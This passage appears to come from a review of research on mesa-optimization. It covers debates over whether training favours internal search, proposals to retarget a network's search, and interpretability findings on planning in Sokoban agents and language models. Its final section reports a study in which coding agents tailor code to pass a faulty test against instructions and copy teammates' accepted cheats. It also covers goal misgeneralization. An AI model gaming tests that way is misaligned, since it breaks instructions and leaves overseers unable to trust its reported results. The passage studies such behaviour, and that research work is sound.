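Richard Ngo objected to the new definition of a mesa-controller. He could not see what it excluded, and asked whether it was just a synonym for "capable". He preferred to speak of competent policies, which sometimes implement search, learning, both, or neither. This would make clear that controllers are the default rather than a special category alongside searchers, and would leave room for mesa-learners, with or without search.

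Demski accepted that the definition was too broad and decided to exclude totally myopic systems. Roughly, a myopic system aims only at its immediate output and not at what that output leads to. A highly competent question-answering system of this sort may give bad answers, but it doesn't systematically steer the world toward any particular outcome. Myopia also matters for deception, because a system has no reason to protect its objective from training unless that objective extends beyond the current step. Demski never finished revising the definition, however. He wrote that there might be several reasonable definitions of "totally myopic" and that he wasn't sure which he wanted.

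Adam Shimi suggested thinking of inner optimizers as goal-directed systems. On his reading, the 2019 paper argued that very competent systems would be organized around a goal instead of a mess of heuristics, and such organization need not involve search. He presented goal-directedness as a concept that still needed work, so his alternative was incomplete in the same way as Demski's.

Later in 2021, in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski wrote that "internal search" was too vague for formal work. He listed several possible replacements, including ordinary generalization error (with extra weight on mistakes at critical moments if necessary), explicit goals, and the amount of inference a system does after deployment. He wanted a definition that covers all the dangerous cases and some harmless ones, so that ruling out everything it covers would also rule out the danger. In the comments,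 he revised his 2019 distinction, redefining selection as optimization with all the information needed to score the options and control as optimization without it. This version puts more emphasis on the information available to a system and less on its internal workings.

### Does training favour search?

The 2019 argument that training would produce searchers relied on compression, since a general search procedure can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour it generates. Ivan Vendrov disputed this argument in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022). He argued that short programs appeal to human programmers because their time costs more than the computer's. If running time didn't matter, the best way to sort a list might be a very short program that shuffles it until it is in order.

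Deep learning works under a different constraint. Vendrov's example was a network with at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Gradient descent searches for the weights that perform best within those limits, and any computation the network uses to compare candidates is unavailable for a better policy. He thought the result was more likely to be a diffuse bundle of heuristics.

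Vendrov said his claim doesn't apply to control, and that a network might still learn to search in tasks with few shortcuts, such as randomized mazes. He also had an intuition that, at a given level of capability, a searcher is more brittle and more likely to fail catastrophically in new conditions than a controller. If both the claim and the intuition are right, training favours the safer kind of system.

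The most substantial reply was John Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), which defines general-purpose search as any process that takes in one of a wide range of goals and returns a plan. Wentworth thought that people were picturing search as proposing complete plans and discarding the bad ones. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store instead looks first for a free hour, because their calendar is full, and chooses the store later, because there are plenty of stores.

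Such a process can produce its own shortcuts by relaxing the problem, which means ignoring some of its constraints. A maze is trivial if you ignore the walls, because you can head straight for the exit, and the straight-line distance to the exit is still a useful guide in the real maze. Straight-line distance works for any exit, so the shortcut depends more on the environment than on the goal. Thane Ruthenis added that new problems keep arising whose answers nobody could have memorized, which creates direct pressure toward general methods.

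Vendrov conceded that relaxation was a strong argument for expecting something like A*, a standard algorithm that uses estimates of the remaining distance to decide which path to explore next, but he did not accept the compression argument. He thought that gradient descent with the usual penalty on large weights favours small weights rather than short descriptions. If GPT-3 were a short program, he argued, it should be possible to compress it to a tenth or a hundredth of its parameters, but he believed the practical limit was about half. Lucius Bushnaq replied that he had some mathematics suggesting the two preferences might be roughly equivalent, and questioned why anyone should expect a tenfold reduction. Vendrov said that an equivalence would change his mind.

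### Direct and amortised optimization

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), Beren Millidge moved the question from how many candidates a system compares to when it does its optimizing. A direct optimizer works out the best answer to each new situation on the spot, as a chess program does when it searches a tree of moves. An amortised optimizer learns from many solved examples a function that goes straight from situation to answer. In symbols, for a situation x, an answer y and a loss L that measures how bad the answer is, they solve

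direct: y* = argmin over y of L(x, y)

amortised: φ* = argmin over φ of Σᵢ D(f_φ(xᵢ), yᵢ*)

where φ stands for the weights of the learned function f, and D measures how far its answers are from the solutions yᵢ*. The second minimization is expensive, but it happens during training. Afterwards, each new answer costs only one run of f.

Millidge thought amortised optimizers were probably much safer overall than direct ones. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can behave in ways unrelated to its past behaviour, while an amortised one can do only what its learned function generalizes to, so its behaviour should stay closer to its training data and be easier to predict. He also thought advanced AI would probably be mostly amortised with some direct optimization, as people are. This is a better argument for worrying less about controllers than the one Demski answered in 2021, because it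 gives a reason why they might not be as effective as search far from training. Controllers can still be harmful closer to training, since the key-hoarding agents were amortised too.

In these terms, mesa-optimization happens when an amortised system develops a direct optimizer inside it. Millidge thought this would be difficult within a single forward pass, one run through the network's layers, because the number of steps is fixed and tree search needs repetition and branching. A commenter thought he was too confident about what direct optimization requires. Millidge also described how an optimizer could form across many passes, since a language model reads its own earlier output, especially if the model has a scratchpad. OpenAI's later o-series models write out long reasoning before they answer, so arguments about the limited steps in one pass cover only part of what they do.

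*Clarifying mesa-optimization* (2023) rejected a strict division between networks that search and networks that don't. Its example was a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who relies on heuristics shaped by years of careful searching instead of running a tree search. The post predicted that networks would mix such heuristics with fragments of search, and that this ability would grow gradually as models improved. It cited AlphaGo Zero, whose network still plays very well with its tree search switched off, but granted that the network could be either simulating moves or using good heuristics.

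The post also made testable predictions. A network that learns to solve knapsack problems, which involve packing the most valuable items under a weight limit, should not rediscover the standard algorithms, and GPT-3 should use different internal machinery to suggest moves in chess and in Go. Commenters thought that a deep enough network might well learn the standard knapsack method, and cited work suggesting that transformers carry out something close to gradient descent on the examples in a prompt. If the post is right, researchers will not find a single search module that could serve as a warning sign, and asking how far ahead a system can plan will be more useful than asking whether it searches.

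### Retargeting the search

The disagreement matters most for proposals that depend on finding a searcher, such as the one Wentworth made in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). His method applies if researchers can read a network's internal workings, and if the network contains both a general search process and a concept close to what they want, such as the user's intention. They would locate the search process and the concept, then rewire the search to aim at that concept. Wentworth said this would completely eliminate the inner alignment problem. Researchers would still have to choose the right target, and he didn't think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

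Shah expected that the systems that matter would not have a retargetable search. A system that can do 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten or a million, but then most of the work would be generating them, and changing the final comparison may not change much. Wentworth answered that the search process could generate the heuristics itself, through relaxation, and call itself on smaller problems, so one would redirect only the outermost call. Shah accepted that a network could be built this way and saw no very strong reason why retargeting it would fail, but he still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training.

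Another commenter gave the chess engine Stockfish as an example of a search that is hard to redirect. Stockfish searches, but it gets its speed from heuristics that estimate who is winning. If someone told it to maximize the number of pawns it ever has, those heuristics and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Wentworth replied that most of the risk would come from more general systems than this.

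Neither Stockfish nor the algebraic program from the earlier illustration fits Wentworth's picture. Stockfish searches, but much of its goal is built into its heuristics, while the algebraic program has a target that is easy to change but does no search. Retargeting therefore depends on how cleanly the goal separates from the rest of the system, which is closer to Demski's criterion of an explicit goal than to the 2019 definition. Wentworth allowed that his assumption might fail, but thought that a system without retargetable search might not be very dangerous anyway, a view that Demski's 2021 revision contradicts.

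## What has been found inside trained networks up to 2026

It is partly an empirical question whether trained networks search and whether they store a goal that someone could find and change. By 2026 researchers had looked inside several networks to find out. The most detailed results come from a small network that plays a puzzle game.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push may make the level impossible. Arthur Guez and colleagues showed in 2019 that a recurrent network could learn to play very well through ordinary reinforcement learning, without a built-in planner or model of the game. The network also solved more levels when it had to wait a few steps before moving. This could be a sign of planning, but good heuristics might have the same effect.

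Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network of this type. Its internal state has the same layout as the board, with 32 activations for each square in each of three layers. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use weighted sums of activations. Each probe used the activations for a single square to predict whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. These probes performed far better than probes given only the board, so the network itself had computed much of the answer. The predictions across the whole board formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

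A probe can pick up information that the network never uses. To test for this, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the activations so that the probe would output "never" along the short route and the right direction at the start of the long one. If the probed activations represented the agent's plan, the edits should make it take the long route. Edits to the agent's own walking route succeeded in 90 to 99 percent of attempts, depending on the layer, compared with 28 to 34 percent for random edits of similar size. Edits to a box's route succeeded in 56 to 81 percent of attempts, compared with 4 to 32 percent for random edits.

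Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, got similar results on hard levels from a standard collection. Their probe predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps ahead. They also found that the agent sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Making the network wait six steps at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early circles, which suggests that the circling gave the network time to finish its plan.

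### Competing paths

A network can form a plan without searching for it. Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans or parts of plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They trained a probe to find such values, but it failed. The network also did not need more thinking time on levels where A* search has to examine more positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search. Bush and colleagues thought it did, but their evidence that it evaluated plans consisted of examples, such as one in which the network first planned a direct route that was infeasible and then switched to a longer one.

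In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the network's algorithm from its weights. They found that the network stores its plan in "path channels", each of which holds one number per square. A high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing the values that 59 of these channels carried over from the previous step reduced the solve rate by 57.6 percent, while doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5 percent.

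The network builds a plan by starting short path segments at the boxes and the targets. It extends them forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, turning only when it can't go straight. Obstacles produce negative numbers that spread back along a segment and erase it, leaving room for another route. If two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. The researchers tested this suppression on a level where a box could go right and then down, or down and then right. Both routes appeared at first, but one soon replaced the other. After the researchers cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

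This comes close to the 2019 definition of an optimizer, since the network holds alternatives and keeps one. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist, and gave their network as an example. In 2024 they had probed for a value attached to each plan, but the competition they found in 2025 takes place square by square.

Their case for an explicit objective is weaker. They argue that the path activations work somewhat like a learned value function, which scores possible moves. In training, the agent lost 0.1 points for every step, so it should prefer short routes, and it does. But the path activations don't measure length. Segments grow only a few squares at a time, so the shorter route usually connects first and the agent takes it. The researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Someone who read only the network's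 stored values would miss its preference for short routes. A commenter had raised a similar problem with Demski in 2021, warning that a value could be spread over many parts of a system.

Vendrov's argument against inner search made an exception for tasks with few shortcuts, and Sokoban is one of them. The network's design also helped, because its internal state is shaped like the board. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a second game and in a different kind of network, but they left open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. As far as anyone can tell, the Sokoban agent's goal is the one its trainers intended, so it is not an example of inner misalignment.

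### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models are much larger, and nothing in them is laid out like a game board. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyming word before it writes the line that ends with it. Given a line about grabbing a carrot, the model wrote one that ended in "rabbit", and a representation of "rabbit" was active before it began that line. When the researchers changed this representation, both the last word and the words leading up to it changed.

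Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned this into a two-part test. An internal representation must cause the model to produce a particular later word, and it must also shape the text before that word so that the word fits. Their simplest case was "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must already represent "accountant" to write "an" instead of "a". Of the five Qwen-3 models they tested, the largest, with 14 billion weights, usually got "an" right, and the two smallest always chose "a".

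The models that succeeded had internal features for "accountant" before they wrote "an". Switching these features off made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five when a model had failed made "an" much more likely, even in medium-sized models that often got it wrong. This partial ability fits the prediction in *Clarifying mesa-optimization* that planning would grow gradually. In couplets, the larger Qwen models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme early, but they seldom wrote the line to lead up to it.

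Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, showed that a probe can suggest a plan the model doesn't use. In large models from three families, they could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the new rhyme up to 63 percent of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it almost never did, because these models kept relying on the last word of the first line. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports a similar split between smaller models, where steering the rhyme at the line break works in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B.

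A rhyme chosen in advance is more like the missile's target in Demski's 2019 post than the chess program's tree of moves. The model can steer toward the rhyme, but these rhyme experiments do not identify a procedure that scores several candidate words and keeps the best. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) comes closest to showing such a comparison. It studied the small model Gemma-2-2B on programming tasks and found that the model planned on some tasks and improvised on others, with no clear pattern, and sometimes chose the wrong one of several competing plans.

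### Search in writing

Reasoning models can try out alternatives in text before they answer. During the dispute over retargeting, Shah argued that search uses computation less efficiently than heuristics do. After OpenAI released its o-series models, which perform better when they reason in writing for longer, a commenter called that argument ironic.

Shah stood by his position, saying it had always been obvious that longer thinking would give better results, and that this is very different from having an explicitly represented goal that someone could swap for another. He seriously doubted that the first transformative AI systems would have such a goal. The Sokoban work supports his distinction, because that network also did better with more time, and the 2024 team could not tell from the improvement whether the network was comparing plans or refining one.

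The commenter replied that this kind of search would be easy to redirect. The model proposes answers and an evaluator, such as a theorem prover or the model's own reading of the prompt, rejects the bad ones, so changing the evaluator or the prompt changes the target. Shah agreed that this would work for systems in the near future, and pointed out that a new prompt already redirects any chatbot. But he said that if it kept working all the way to superintelligence, alignment would have turned out not to be a problem. Retargeting is meant for systems that don't reliably pursue the goal in the prompt, and editing the prompt is not enough to redirect them.

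### The coin at the end of the level

A system can also pursue the wrong goal without any sign of search. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and then moved it to random places. The agents still skilfully reached the end of the level, but often missed the coin.

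Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and got the same result. They also found that a little variety in training prevented the failure. Agents trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in it.

Like the key-hoarding agents in Barnett's game, these agents may have followed a simple rule, such as "keep going right and avoid obstacles", or something more complicated. Demski's broader 2021 definition of a mesa-controller covers both cases. The remedy is the same for both, but the designers have to guess which feature of the levels to vary.

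### Recalling a task or learning one

The 2020 debate about GPT-3 left open whether a model with frozen weights learns new tasks from its prompt or only recognizes tasks from its training. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found a setting where they could tell the two apart.

Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The prompt contained up to 16 examples, each consisting of an input x and an output y = w·x plus some noise, and a small transformer had to predict the next output. In training, w always came from a fixed collection of M tasks. A predictor that only recognizes tasks would average the members of this collection, giving each one, wᵢ, a weight proportional to

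exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, so that tasks which fit the examples badly hardly count. A predictor that can learn any task of this kind would instead estimate w directly by ridge regression, a standard statistical method:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X and y contain all the examples so far, and I is the identity matrix.

A one-number example, not from the paper, shows the difference between the recognizer and ridge regression. Suppose the collection contains only w = 1 and w = −1, but the true value in the prompt is 2. Each example has x = 1 and y = 2, and σ² = 0.25 as in the experiment. The recognizer's estimate is almost exactly 1 after one example and stays there with more. Ridge regression gives 2/1.25 = 1.6 after one example and 8/4.25, or about 1.88, after four.

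With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the recognizer and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved toward ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more data from the same tasks made the transformer more like the recognizer. Above that threshold, it made the transformer more like ridge regression, even though the recognizer would have scored better on the training tasks.

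Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explained the switch as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. They treat the network as a mixture of a memorizing predictor, which knows the training tasks, and a generalizing one, which knows the wider family they came from. After N steps of training, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorizing is

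γN^(1−α) ΔL − log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β)

where ΔL is how much better memorizing predicts the training data, and K_M and K_G measure the complexity of the two predictors. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing each predictor's code and data, and fitted α, β and γ to the trained networks. Early in training the second term dominates, so the network uses the simpler, general method. The first term grows with training and may eventually tip the network into memorizing. The more tasks there are, the more complex the memorizing predictor becomes and the later this happens. The formula predicted the networks' outputs very well in three kinds of task; for regression, it explained 97 percent of the variation on average.

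This gives some support to the 2019 compression argument, since these networks favour simple solutions at first. But the preference can fade with training, and it was weaker in wider networks.

Researchers still disagree about whether generalization lasts. Raventós and colleagues found that above their threshold, more training only brought the transformer closer to the general method. In a different task, Wurgaft and colleagues found that the network slowly drifted toward memorizing even with many training tasks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) supports the idea of a threshold. It estimates that a network trained on more than about 7,000 tasks would never start memorizing, because the delay before memorizing grew so steeply with the number of tasks in its experiments.

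Task location and learning therefore both occur in trained networks, and the same network can shift from one to the other during training. But the learning is narrow. A transformer that can solve any regression problem of a given size is still far from a mesa-learner in Demski's general-purpose sense.

### Agents that copy a cheat

Adaptation during use can also make a model behave worse. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which AI agents had to solve programming problems. One of the tests for each problem was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke this rule to pass the faulty test, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

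Most of the experiments used the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna. Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Agents in teams could read their teammates' earlier programs, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The weights were fixed throughout, so the difference came from what the agents had read.

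The change mostly stayed within the conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next in 70 percent of cases, even though they no longer had teammates' work to copy, compared with 32 percent for agents that had seen no earlier work on the first problem. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39 percent versus 32 percent. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, where nothing was marked as accepted, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

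Vaid considers two explanations. An accepted cheat may show agents that cheating is allowed, or it may show them how to do it. A sentence saying that programs which pass the visible tests are accepted led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat without seeing an example, which supports the first explanation. The second is supported by the finding that 68 percent of agents (down from 96 percent) still copied the cheat when a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat.

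Behavior clearly changes with context here while the weights stay the same, but that does not by itself show search or a learned objective. A rule such as "do what has been accepted before" would explain much of it, similar to the rule Wichers proposed for the DeepMind networks. Vaid looked inside only one model, the small Llama-3.1-8B, using a probe for the idea that cheating was permitted. The probe read higher when the cheat was marked as accepted than when it had no label, but the margins of error overlap.

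Models also responded very differently to the same record. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in every one. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain the variation.
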